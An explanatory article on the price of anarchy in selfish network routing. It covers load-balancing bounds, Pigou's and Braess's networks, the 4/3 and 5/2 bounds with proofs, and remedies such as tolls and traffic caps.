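# The price of anarchy in decentralised communication and information networks

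## What the price of anarchy measures

The price of anarchy is a ratio that compares the worst stable outcome in a shared system where all participants act in their own interest with the best outcome a planner in charge of everybody could arrange. Computer scientists introduced it around 2000 with the Internet in mind, where users and companies send traffic over shared links and no authority chooses the routes. A ratio of 1 means that self-interest does not make the group worse off, while a ratio of 2 means that the group can end up with twice the delay or expense it would have under the best plan.

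### Two senders and two links

Two computers each have one unit of data to send, and each chooses for itself between two identical links to the same destination. The delay on a link equals the amount of traffic on it, so each computer's delay is 1 if they choose different links and 2 if they choose the same one.

Game theorists call this situation a game. The computers are its players, and each player's possible choices (link A or link B) are its strategies. Each player has a cost, here its delay, which depends on the choices of all the players. The social cost is the sum of the players' costs, and the social optimum is the outcome with the lowest social cost. In this game the optimum is one computer on each link, with a total delay of 2.

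A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. When each computer uses a different link, the outcome is an equilibrium because either computer would double its delay by moving. When both use link A, either could halve its delay by moving, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium, every player settles on one strategy.

Players may also randomise, which gives mixed equilibria. Suppose each computer tosses a fair coin to choose its link. Whichever link one computer picks, the other picks the same one half the time, so the expected delay is 1.5 on either link and neither computer can do better by choosing differently. The total expected delay is now 3.

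The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the social optimum, so for these two computers it is 3/2. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, which here gives 2/2, or 1.

### The worst equilibrium and the best one

The gap between the two ratios can be very large, even when no player chooses at random. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007) give an example in their textbook chapter *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*. In a version with ten players, ten offices need a connection between the same two cities. They can lease one line for 10 a month or an equally good one for 1.10, and offices on the same line split its price equally.

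If all ten offices lease the cheap line, each pays 0.11 and no office would save by switching. If all ten lease the expensive line, each pays 1, and an office that switched alone would pay the full 1.10 for the cheap line, so none switches. These are the only two pure equilibria, and they cost 1.10 and 10 in total. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is about 9. With more offices, and an expensive line whose total price rises in proportion to their number, the price of anarchy is roughly the number of offices.

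The price of stability is the relevant figure when a designer can steer players to the best equilibrium. When nothing steers them, there is no reason to expect that equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is the safer figure. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) coined the term "price of stability" in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, with network protocols in mind. A protocol designer in effect proposes an arrangement to all users, who then accept it or defect, so the designer can aim for the best equilibrium. For networks whose users split the cost of each link equally, they proved that the best equilibrium costs at most a logarithmic factor more than the optimum.

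Some games are about value instead of cost, such as those in which users divide a link's bandwidth and each benefits from their part. For these games, the equivalent of the cost ratio is the share of the optimum, which is the value at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible value. This share is at most 1, while the cost ratio is at least 1, and 1 means no loss in both cases. Roughgarden and Tardos use this convention, but many papers invert the fraction, so a "price of anarchy of 3/2" for a game about value in those papers is a share of 2/3.

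### Where the question came from

By the 1990s, it was well known that selfish behaviour can leave everybody worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example, two players each do what is best for them whatever the other does. In Roughgarden and Tardos's version, each ends up with a cost of 4 when both could have had 2. The new idea was to look for a guaranteed limit on the damage.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, asked how much performance the Internet loses because its users act selfishly and without a regulator. Earlier work on networks had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. They compared it with the worst equilibrium instead, because they wanted to measure the loss from lack of coordination, and using the best equilibrium assumes some coordination. They called this measure the coordination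 ratio. Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, and the old name fell out of use.

Their model extends the two-link game to any number of senders, with loads of any size, who choose among m identical parallel links. The delay on a link is the total load on it. The social cost is the expected load on the busiest link, which an engineer would monitor when balancing work across machines, rather than the sum of the delays.

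At an equilibrium, each sender's expected delay is at most 2 − 1/m times the optimum, where m is the number of links and the optimum is the smallest load a planner could achieve on the busiest link. A sender uses only the links on which it expects the least delay, and that delay is at most the average over all m links. The average is the sender's own load plus 1/m of the other senders' combined load, or 1/m of the total load plus (m − 1)/m of its own. The optimum is at least 1/m of the total load and at least as large as any one sender's load, so the average is at most 1 + (m − 1)/m, or 2 − 1/m, times the optimum.

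For two links, this limits every sender's expected delay to 3/2 times the optimum, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that the same limit holds for the expected load on the busier link. If each sender's traffic has a probability of at most 3/4 of landing on the busier link, the expected load there is at most three quarters of all traffic. Even a planner must put at least half the traffic on the busier link, so the ratio is at most 3/2. Otherwise, some sender has a probability above 3/4. That sender and another can both land on the busier link only by sharing it, which adds to their delay, and the earlier bound limits that delay. Summing over the other senders gives 3/2 again. The example of the two coin-tossing computers has a ratio of exactly 3/2, so no smaller bound is possible.

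The limit rises above 3/2 as links are added. Let m senders with one unit each choose among m links at random. A planner would put one sender on each link, for a maximum load of 1. Random choice leaves some links empty and puts several senders on others, and the expected load on the busiest link grows in proportion to log m / log log m. This expression grows slowly but without bound, and is about 3.6 for a thousand links and 5.3 for a million. In 1999 Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou had only this lower bound and a weaker upper one, and later work showed that the lower bound is essentially tight. For links of different speeds, Czumaj and Vöcking (2002), in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*, showed that the limit is of order log m / log log log m, which is slightly higher.

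The price of anarchy came from computer science, although economists had studied inefficient equilibria for much longer. In *The Price of Anarchy*, an article for the newsletter of the applied mathematicians' society SIAM, Robinson (2004) asked several of the people involved why. Papadimitriou answered that economists do not regard the social optimum as attainable, while computer scientists come from engineered systems, where it is the normal state of affairs. Computer scientists also already used worst-case ratios to measure what an algorithm loses through limited computing power or not knowing the future, dividing its result by the best possible one. They could measure the loss from lack of coordination in the same way. The 1999 paper shared the 2012 Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science, according to *Why Study the Price of Anarchy?* (2012) in Communications of the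 ACM.

### Choices that move the number

A price of anarchy means little unless the choices used to define it are stated. In the game with m unit senders and m links, for example, it can be 1, just under 2, or unbounded, depending on three choices unrelated to how the links work.

The price of anarchy depends on the choice of social cost. Suppose m senders with equal loads each choose one of m identical links at random, which is an equilibrium. Each sender expects a delay of 2 − 1/m, compared with 1 at the optimum, so if social cost is the sum of delays, the equilibrium is always less than twice as bad as the optimum. If social cost is the expected load on the busiest link, the ratio grows without limit as m grows. Both measures give 3/2 for two links, but for three links the sum of delays gives 5/3 and the busiest link gives 17/9. A third measure, the highest expected delay of any one sender,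 also gives 2 − 1/m. Roughgarden and Tardos consider it arguably undesirable. One drawback is that it stays below 2 even though, when m is large, some link almost always carries far more than twice the optimal load.

The price of anarchy also depends on which equilibria count. If only pure equilibria do, the senders always end up on separate links and the price of anarchy is exactly 1, so all of the loss comes from the mixed equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium seems more natural than the pure ones for identical programs that cannot communicate, because they can do little except choose at random. Game theorists also study wider notions of equilibrium, in which the players' random choices may be correlated, and some of these describe where learning players end up over time. Each wider notion includes every equilibrium of the narrower ones, so the price of anarchy can only stay the same or rise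 as the notion widens.

The price of anarchy also depends on the range of networks considered. Roughgarden's survey *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (2007) defines the ratio for one instance, meaning one network with given traffic, and for a class of instances, as the highest ratio (strictly, the supremum) among them. The two values can differ greatly. Suppose the two computers have loads of 10 and 1 instead of 1 and 1. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, but now the busier link carries 10 half the time and 11 the other half, against an optimum of 10, so the price of anarchy of this instance is 1.05. The 3/2 is the price of anarchy for the class of all possible loads on two links. Both definitions are in current use. For example, *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (2026), on selfish users who spread work over servers of different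 speeds, defines the ratio for a single instance.

A bound for a class of games is more useful to a designer who does not know future traffic. It is also pessimistic for any particular network, though people often quote it as a forecast. A bound exists only if the class is narrow enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one can raise the cost of the equilibrium without limit while the optimum stays the same, so no bound holds for games in general.

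### Adding a constant to every cost

Suppose the traffic of both computers must first cross an access line that adds a delay of 8. Each computer faces the same decision as before, because the added delay doesn't depend on which link it takes afterwards, so both tossing a coin is still an equilibrium. But each now expects a delay of 9.5, against 9 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy has dropped from 1.5 to about 1.06.

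Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Invariant Price of Anarchy* that a road traffic modeller can bring the ratio as close to 1 as desired by including a longer stretch of road that every driver has to use. Subtracting 0.9 from every delay in the original game instead raises the ratio to 0.6/0.1, or 6, and *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) gives examples of shifted costs in which it is unbounded. Shifting costs is nonetheless routine. A set of MIT lecture notes on the subject turns payoffs into costs by reversing the sign and adding a constant large enough to make everything positive. The equilibria stay the same, which is the notes' correct justification, but the ratio changes.

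Similar trouble arises when players' payoffs are in different units. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives a two-player game in which the best total value is 6 and the equilibrium total is 4. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 changes no decision, but the totals become 13 and 8, so the equilibrium's share of the optimum falls from 0.67 to 0.62.

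The remedy in the 2025 paper measures each player's saving relative to a reservation cost, the cost at which that player would give up and stay at home, so a constant added to every cost cancels out. It then combines the savings according to which comparisons between people the planner is prepared to make. The planner can add them if everybody's costs are in the same unit, multiply them if they are not, or use only the worst-off player's saving. This choice can change whether a toll appears to help. In a toy network with two travellers, a toll raised the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086 under the sum, lowered it from 1.134 to 1.057 under the product, and left it at 1.143 under the worst-off traveller's saving. In a simulation of Zurich with 14,178 trips, high enough tolls were better than none under the sum, but no toll in the tested range was better than none for the worst-off group.

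Measuring savings relative to reservation costs removes the effect of the access line, but somebody has to choose those costs. A very high reservation cost makes all savings large and nearly equal, which pushes the ratio towards 1, much as a long access line does. The plain ratio is easier to justify for communication networks than for most games, because delay in milliseconds has a natural zero and a common unit. A modeller still has to decide whether to include the delay that nobody can influence.

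### What the ratio leaves out

The price of anarchy is calculated from totals or maxima, so it does not measure how the burden is divided among users. The optimum may well be less fair than the equilibrium. In a standard example from Roughgarden's survey, all users have a delay of 1 at equilibrium, while the optimum gives half of them a delay of 1 and the other half 1/2. No one is worse off at that optimum, but Roughgarden's doctoral thesis, *Selfish Routing* (2002), also describes a network in which the optimum makes some users worse off by sending them along a slow path to reduce the total delay.

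The ratio also doesn't show whether players will reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden and Tardos set that question aside in their chapter, but admit that a bound is much more compelling if players are expected to reach one. In many network games, simple self-interested adjustment leads to an equilibrium in reasonable time, but in some important ones nobody can guarantee this. Roughgarden and Tardos also note that a "typical" equilibrium would be attractive to measure, but that defining one that is both meaningful and tractable had proved very hard.

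Engineers had more basic doubts, which Robinson reports from a 2004 workshop for researchers on electricity and communication networks. Sean Meyn, an electrical engineer at the University of Illinois, warned that power systems behave over short periods in ways that an equilibrium model does not capture. Ross Baldick of the University of Texas argued that, over longer periods, high prices attract new generating companies, which then bring prices down, and that this may be the main benefit of having a market. The price of anarchy leaves out this effect because it compares two outcomes with a fixed set of players.

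## Traffic that can be split between routes

The two computers in the previous section each carried half of all the traffic, so either could double the other's delay. On a busy network, though, a single user barely affects anyone else's delay. A common model therefore treats traffic as a fluid that can divide between routes in any proportion, with each user contributing a negligible share. Transport researchers have used this model since the 1950s. Roughgarden and Tardos's *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) gave the first bounds on its price of anarchy.

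The network is a set of nodes joined by links, and a fixed amount of traffic has to travel from each source to its destination. Each link has a continuous latency function, which gives the delay on the link for any amount of traffic and never falls as traffic grows. The delay of a route is the sum of the delays on its links, and the social cost is the total delay of all the traffic.

At a Nash equilibrium, all the routes in use between a source and its destination have the same delay, and no unused route is faster. Transport researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium, after J. G. Wardrop, who described it in 1952. The same equilibrium arises if a routing protocol, rather than the users, sends packets along the path with the least delay. Choosing at random caused all the loss in the earlier game but makes no difference here, because each user's traffic is so small. On two identical links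 the traffic splits in half, which is optimal.

### Pigou's two links

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described a simple network with an efficiency loss. One unit of traffic has to cross from one node to another and can be split between two links. The delay on one link is always 1, and the delay on the other equals the amount of traffic on it.

All the traffic takes the variable link, because its delay is never more than the constant link's delay of 1 and is less whenever some traffic takes the constant link. Everybody then has a delay of 1, so the total delay is 1. If a planner puts an amount y on the variable link and the rest on the constant one, the total delay is y² + (1 − y), which is lowest at y = 1/2, where it is 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3.

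Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, show how the ratio changes with the amount of traffic r. Up to r = 1/2, selfish traffic and a planner would both use only the variable link, so the ratio is 1. Between 1/2 and 1, the ratio is r²/(r − 1/4), which rises to 4/3. Beyond 1, both would send the extra traffic over the constant link, and the ratio is r/(r − 1/4), which falls to 1.14 at r = 2 and 1.03 at r = 10.

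Larger networks behave similarly. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) report in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* that, under general assumptions, the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. In studies of real networks, it rises and falls between these extremes, with sharp kinks, and stays far below the worst case.

### Braess's network

The mathematician Dietrich Braess found a stranger example in 1968. One unit of traffic travels from s to t through either node v or node w. The links from s to v and from w to t each have a delay equal to their traffic. The links from v to t and from s to w each have a constant delay of 1. The two routes are equally good, so half the traffic takes each, and everybody has a delay of 1/2 + 1 = 1.5.

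Now somebody adds a link with no delay from v to w. The delay from s to v is at most 1, so reaching w through v is never slower than taking the direct link from s to w. Likewise, going from v to t through w is never slower than taking the direct link from v to t. All traffic therefore follows s, v, w, t. Every user has a delay of 2 and would still have a delay of 2 on either of the old routes, so nobody gains by switching. The planner's best total is still 1.5, so the ratio is again 4/3.

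Joel Cohen and Paul Horowitz built a mechanical version of Braess's paradox in 1991, with a weight hanging from two springs joined by a string, and slack strings alongside. Cutting the taut string in the middle makes the weight rise. Force corresponds to traffic and distance to delay, so cutting the string is equivalent to closing the zero-delay link. Roughgarden and Tardos show that their bound for routing applies here too: cutting strings and springs can't reduce the weight's distance from the support to less than 3/4 of the original.

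The worst case of the paradox depends on the latency functions and the size of the network. A planner can always leave a link empty, so closing links cannot reduce the delay of selfish traffic by a factor greater than the price of anarchy, which is at most 4/3 for straight-line latency functions. With steeper functions, Roughgarden describes networks of n nodes (n even) in which closing some links divides everybody's delay by n/2. This is the largest possible factor for a network of n nodes with a single source and destination. With two source-destination pairs, the harm can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In one family of networks, adding a single link raises the two groups' delays from 0 and 1 to two successive Fibonacci numbers, which increase with the size of the network.

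Braess's paradox is also hard to detect: even with straight-line latency functions, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish networks where it increases latency by the full factor of 4/3 from networks where it is absent, unless P = NP. The section on repeated routing covers whether the paradox occurs with people in laboratory experiments.

### Why an equilibrium exists, and what selfish users ignore

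Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten proved in 1956 that the model always has an equilibrium. The potential is the sum, over all links, of the area under each link's latency function up to its current traffic. Each area is the total delay the link's traffic would experience if it arrived a little at a time and each newcomer experienced only the delay at the moment it arrived.

Moving a small amount of traffic from one route to another changes the potential by that amount times the difference between the two delays, so the potential falls whenever the new route is faster. When the potential is at its minimum, no traffic can move to a faster route, so the traffic is at equilibrium. A minimum exists because the latency functions are continuous and the ways to divide a fixed amount of traffic form a closed and bounded set.

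The potential is also convex, or bowl-shaped, because delays never fall as traffic grows. Every equilibrium therefore minimises the potential, and all equilibria have the same total delay. This makes the price of anarchy and the price of stability equal in this model, so the debate over which equilibrium to measure does not arise.

In Pigou's network, when a share y of the traffic uses the variable link, the potential is y²/2 + (1 − y), which falls until all the traffic is on that link. The total delay is y² + (1 − y), which falls until y = 1/2 and then rises. The two differ because the potential leaves out the delay that added traffic causes for traffic already on the link.

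On a link with latency function ℓ and traffic y, the total delay is y·ℓ(y), and a little more traffic adds ℓ(y) + y·ℓ′(y) per unit. The term ℓ(y) is the added traffic's own delay. The term y·ℓ′(y) is the additional delay for everybody else on the link, which a selfish user ignores. At the equilibrium of Pigou's network, both terms are 1 on the variable link, so a user there adds 2 per unit of traffic to the total delay but experiences a delay of only 1. The same user would add only 1 per unit on the constant link.

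At an optimum, the sum of ℓ(y) + y·ℓ′(y) over a route's links is equal on all routes in use, provided that y·ℓ(y) is convex. Selfish users would therefore reach an optimum if the latency functions were ℓ(y) + y·ℓ′(y) instead of ℓ(y). If every link's delay is proportional to its traffic, this replacement doubles every delay, which changes nobody's choice of route, so the equilibrium is already optimal. Congestion alone therefore doesn't cause a loss. In Pigou's and Braess's networks, the loss arises because some delays have a fixed part and others grow with traffic.

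### The proof of the 4/3 bound

An affine latency function has the form ax + b, where x is the traffic on the link and a and b are at least 0. Many papers call these functions linear. The potential gives a quick bound for them. A link contributes ax²/2 + bx to the potential and ax² + bx to the total delay, so the potential is between half the total delay and all of it. An equilibrium minimises the potential, so its total delay is at most twice the optimum.

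Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the exact bound is 4/3 for any network and any number of sources and destinations. The shortest proof takes a few lines. For each link, let x be its traffic at equilibrium and y its traffic at the optimum, and let E and O be the total delays at equilibrium and at the optimum.

First, freeze the delay of every link at its equilibrium value, ax + b. Every user is already on a fastest route at these delays, so no other way of routing the same traffic has a lower total at the frozen delays. This holds for the optimal routing in particular:

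E = Σ (ax + b)x ≤ Σ (ax + b)y

The sums run over all links. Mathematicians call this a variational inequality. Next, split each term on the right into the link's true delay at the optimum and an excess:

(ax + b)y = (ay + b)y + a(x − y)y

The terms (ay + b)y add up to O. The excess a(x − y)y is zero or negative if y is at least x. If y is smaller than x, then x − y and y are two numbers that add up to x, and their product is largest when both are x/2. The excess is therefore at most ax²/4, which is at most a quarter of (ax + b)x, the link's total delay at equilibrium. Adding up over the links gives

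E ≤ O + E/4

and hence E ≤ (4/3)O.

In *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses present the same step as a picture, in which the excess is a rectangle that fits inside a triangle above the latency function. In Pigou's network, every inequality in the proof holds with equality because the variable link has b = 0 and the optimum halves its traffic, so the bound cannot be any lower.

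The original proof was longer, but it shows where the 3/4 comes from. It builds up the optimal traffic in two halves. Halving the equilibrium traffic on every link gives an optimal routing for half as many users, with a total delay of at least E/4. Adding the other half of the users then increases the total delay by at least E/2, because with half the traffic already in place, each added user increases it by at least one user's delay at equilibrium. In Pigou's network, the first half-unit goes on the variable link and has a total delay of 1/4, and the second goes on the constant link and adds 1/2.

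### Steeper latency functions

The bound fails if delay can rise more steeply than a straight line. If the delay on Pigou's variable link is x to the power 100 instead of x, selfish traffic still all takes that link and has a delay of 1. A planner who diverts 4.5% of the traffic to the constant link reduces the total delay to about 0.055, because the variable link has almost no delay at 95.5% load. The ratio of the two totals is about 18, and it grows without limit as the power increases.

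The proof above uses the assumption that latency functions are straight lines only to bound the excess by a quarter. For any other class of latency functions, let β be the largest possible excess on a link as a share of that link's total delay at equilibrium. The rest of the proof still holds, so the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − β). For polynomials of degree p with no negative coefficients, β is p/(p + 1)^(1+1/p).

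| Degree of the polynomials | Price of anarchy | Traffic that a planner moves to the constant link in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.626 | 42% |
| 3 | 1.896 | 37% |
| 4 | 2.151 | 33% |

For large p, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to p / ln p, more slowly than p. At degree 10, the bound is only about 3.5.

These values are exact. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that for any class of latency functions that includes the constant ones, the worst case over all networks, including those with many sources and destinations, occurs in a network like Pigou's, with two nodes joined by two parallel links. The proof bounds the excess on each link separately, and uses the shape of the network only to establish that users are on fastest routes. The theorem originally required y·ℓ(y) to be convex, and Correa,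 Schulz and Stier-Moses later removed that condition.

If no link has a constant delay, the worst case may need many parallel links, or several parallel paths of many links each, but nothing more complicated. The exception is when every delay in the class is zero on an empty link. The upper bound still holds there but can be too high, as it is when delay is proportional to traffic.

The theorem makes the price of anarchy easier to calculate because it reduces a search over all networks to a calculation about one function. The guarantee depends only on the latency functions, so a designer can't lower it by choosing a better layout. Queueing delay rises sharply as a link approaches its capacity, so no bound exists for networks with queues unless the links keep some spare capacity, as the section on Internet-like networks explains.

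Actual losses tend to be much smaller. Traffic engineers usually model roads with polynomials of degree 4, for which the bound is 2.151, but the largest ratio in one set of realistic road networks was 1.15. Correa and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fixed part of the delay, since a drive to work takes a while even at night. If the delay on each empty link is at least a share η of its delay at equilibrium, the bound falls to 1/(1 − (1 − η)β). Rush-hour trips in Los Angeles, the most congested US city in their data, took 1.75 times as long as trips on empty roads. If every road were exactly that congested, the bound would be about 1.3.

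### Twice the traffic

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, for any continuous latency functions that never decrease, the total delay of selfish traffic is at most that of an optimal routing of twice as much traffic. This bound holds even when the price of anarchy is unbounded.

The proof again uses the equilibrium delays, this time as minimums. Let x be the equilibrium traffic on a link, and raise the link's latency function ℓ so that its delay is never less than ℓ(x), even when the link is empty. Every route now has at least the delay that users had at equilibrium, so any routing of twice the traffic has a total delay of at least 2E. The raised functions overstate the true total by at most ℓ(x)·x on each link, because they differ from the original functions only when the link carries less than x, and then by at most ℓ(x). Summed over all links, the overstatement is at most E, so the true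 total delay of the doubled traffic is at least 2E − E = E.

In the network with the power 100, a planner routing two units puts slightly more than one on the constant link, at a cost of 1 per unit. The total cost is just above 1, the cost of routing a single unit selfishly, so the bound would fail if the planner had to route much less than twice the selfish traffic. For affine cost functions, Correa and colleagues show that 5/4 of the traffic is enough, by a short extension of the proof of the 4/3 bound. Pigou's network meets this limit exactly, since optimal routing of 1.25 units costs 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, the same as selfish routing of one unit.

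The comparison with doubled traffic has a practical use in planning capacity. The delay of a simple queue is 1/(u − x), where u is the link's capacity and x is its traffic. For networks with such delays, the theorem implies that selfish routing on links with twice the capacity does at least as well as optimal routing of the same traffic on the original links. Where bandwidth is cheap, adding capacity may well be easier than controlling routes.

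### Charging for the harm

Pigou's remedy was to make users pay for the delay they cause to others. The toll on a link is y·ℓ′(y), the term that selfish users ignore, evaluated at the optimal traffic. On Pigou's variable link this is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, measured in the same unit as delay. When half the traffic is on that link, its users have a delay of 1/2 and a toll of 1/2, which together equal the delay of 1 on the constant link, so nobody wants to switch. The total delay is 3/4. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed that such marginal-cost tolls make the optimum an equilibrium in any network of this kind, if the latency functions are differentiable and all users weigh money against time in the same way.

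The users do not gain, however, because each still bears a total cost of 1 in delay and toll, and the whole improvement of 1/4 becomes revenue. If the operator shares the revenue equally among all users, each user's cost falls to 3/4. If it keeps the money, or if the "toll" is an artificial nuisance, the users are no better off than before. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a general result that, with affine latency functions, marginal-cost tolls never lower the cost to users when that cost includes the tolls.

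Tolls also correct the number of users when people can choose to stay away. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) gives an example with a single link whose delay equals its traffic, and one unit of potential users whose values for the trip are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without a toll, the half who value the trip most will travel, and their total benefit minus their total delay is 1/8. With a toll equal to the delay, only the top third travel and the total rises to 1/6, which is the best possible, so selfish users reach 3/4 of the optimum without a toll.

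Tolls are harder to set in practice. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, note that the required tolls can be complicated, high and unpopular, especially when users differ. A toll that deters one user may not affect another, and this can increase total delay. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) considers a family of toll formulas that an operator applies to each link without knowing the network or its users. Any formula in the family that lowers the worst-case ratio also raises the total delay on some network with mixed users, compared with no tolls.

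Li and colleagues propose a voluntary charge instead. Each link offers a paid priority lane, whose users go ahead of everybody else. If the fee on each link equals the harm that a user does to others at the optimal traffic, the equilibrium is optimal. Nobody pays when a link carries less than its optimal traffic, and everybody pays when it carries more, so the fee then works like an ordinary toll and gives nobody an advantage over other users. The fees have to differ between links, because with one fee for the whole network the ratio can still be 4/3.

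### Steering traffic without tolls

An operator that cannot charge may still control some of the traffic. In the network with the power 100, sending 4.5% of the traffic over the constant link is enough to reach the optimum, because the remaining selfish traffic all takes the variable link, as it does in the optimum. Control helps less in other networks. For parallel links with any latency functions, Roughgarden's survey gives a guarantee of 1/γ times the optimum if the operator controls a share γ of the traffic, so controlling half the traffic limits the ratio to 2. In general networks with several sources and destinations, no such guarantee is possible.

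Navigation apps have a gentler kind of control, because drivers may accept a route that is slightly slower than the fastest one. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) calculates how much this tolerance can reduce delay. In ten copies of Pigou's network placed end to end, selfish users take every variable link and have a delay of 10. An app could instead send each user over one constant link and nine variable ones, with a different tenth of the users on each constant link. Everyone's delay is then 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1, which is 9% lower. The fastest route under this traffic takes 9.0, so each user's route is only about 1% slower than the fastest.

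Here the shape of the network does matter. For affine functions and a small tolerance ε, the total delay can change by a fraction of up to about √ε, or 10% for a tolerance of 1%. Cheng and Jiang find changes of this order in networks like Braess's, with no more than three links on any route. In networks made only of links joined end to end or side by side, the total delay can fall by up to about ε times the number of links on the longest route. The tolerance can also increase the total delay, by only ε in networks of that kind but by up to about √ε in general networks. An app that steers badly, or drivers who are merely careless, could therefore increase delay there about as much as a good app could reduce it.

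A designer can also change the latency functions, and making links slower can help. Christodoulou and colleagues allow only increases in delay, and include the added delay in the total. In Pigou's network, suppose that an access control admits no more than half a unit of traffic to the variable link. Any further traffic there would face an endless queue, so the rest takes the constant link. This routing is optimal, and it is achieved without charging anyone. The same limit produces the optimal routing for any amount of traffic, so the designer need not know the amount in advance.

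The increase has to be sudden. If the new latency functions on a set of parallel links are continuous and the equilibrium changes, some link carries more traffic than before, so its delay is at least as high as before. All links in use have the same delay at an equilibrium with continuous functions, so nobody is better off. With a cap, the variable link can remain faster than the constant one because no more traffic can enter it.

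For two parallel links with arbitrary affine functions, suitable caps reduce the ratio from 4/3 to 5/4. When traffic is heavy, however, the capped link should carry more than the cap allows. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore also study a temporary step, in which the delay jumps up at one level of traffic and returns to its normal course at a higher one. On a road, this could be a speed limit that applies only at intermediate traffic. The step lowers the ratio to 1.192, and they prove that no rule of this general kind, with delays that never fall as traffic grows, can do better than 1.191. For more than two parallel links, they show only that some set of caps brings the ratio strictly below 4/3.

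These results assume that the designer fixes the latency functions first and that the worst possible amount of traffic then arrives. *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks* (2025) studies a designer who has a forecast of the traffic. Christodoulou and colleagues had left networks other than parallel links as a major open problem. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) extends the use of forecasts to general congestion games, in which players choose sets of resources whose costs depend on how many others use them. It covers both users who are individually negligible and users of noticeable size.

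## Whole connections on one route, and the smoothness argument

Fluid traffic is a poor model when a few large connections share a network, because each one affects the others' delay. Splitting a connection over several routes is also often impractical. As Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein note in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (2005), the Internet generally sends all the traffic between a sender and a receiver along one path, because the receiver would otherwise have to reassemble packets that arrive by different paths. When each player must put a whole connection on one route, the worst ratio for affine latency functions rises from 4/3 to 5/2.

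The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the general form of this model, the congestion game, in 1973. It has a finite number of players and a set of resources. Each player picks one set of resources from a list of allowed sets. In a network, the resources are the links, and the allowed sets are the routes between the player's source and destination. The delay of a resource depends only on how many players use it, and a player's cost is the sum of the delays of the resources it picks.

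A pure equilibrium always exists, for much the same reason as with fluid traffic. The potential is now a sum over resources, and a resource with x users contributes its delay with 1 user, plus its delay with 2 users, and so on up to x. When a player moves to reduce its delay, its old delays leave this sum and its new ones enter, so the potential falls by exactly as much as the player's delay does. The number of outcomes is finite, so these moves must end, and they can end only at an equilibrium. With fluid traffic all equilibria have the same total delay, but here their total delays can differ a lot.

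### Three players and six resources

The standard worst case comes from Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, also from 2005. Three players share six resources, and the delay of each resource equals its number of users. Each player has a short route and a long one:

| Player | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u1, v1 | u2, v2, v3 |
| 2 | u2, v2 | u3, v3, v1 |
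| 3 | u3, v3 | u1, v1, v2 |

If all three players take their short routes, no two share a resource, so each has a cost of 2 and the total is 6. Every route has at least two resources, so this is the optimum.

If all three take their long routes, each u resource has one user and each v resource has two. Each player's delay is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the total is 15. If player 1 alone goes back to its short route, the delay on u1 becomes 2, because player 3 is already there, and the delay on v1 becomes 3, because players 2 and 3 are both there. Player 1's delay would still be 5, and the same holds for the other two players. The long routes are therefore an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 15/6, or 5/2.

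Every player at this equilibrium is indifferent between staying and leaving, so even a slight preference for the short route would break it. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, learning players move away from it (explained in the section on repeated routing). Everyone taking the short route is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability in this game is 1.

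The same ratio occurs in a real network with three nodes. Awerbuch and colleagues use nodes U, V and W and four connections: U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V. The links that lead back into U have no delay, and the delay on each of the other four equals its load. If every connection takes the direct link, each has a delay of 1, and the total is 4. If every connection goes through the third node instead, the two that start at U have a delay of 3 and the other two have a delay of 2, for a total of 10. Again, no connection gains by going back to the direct link alone.

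### The 5/2 and 2.618 bounds

Both 2005 papers proved that a pure equilibrium of a congestion game with affine latency functions is at most 5/2 times worse than the optimum. The ratio can reach 5/2 only with three or more players, and with two the largest possible ratio is 2. If all N players have the same routes to choose from, the limit is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which is 1.6 for two players and 2.29 for ten, and approaches 5/2 as N grows.

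Awerbuch and colleagues also allowed connections of different sizes. The delay on a link then depends on its total load, and the social cost weights each connection's delay by its size. The limit rises to (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618.

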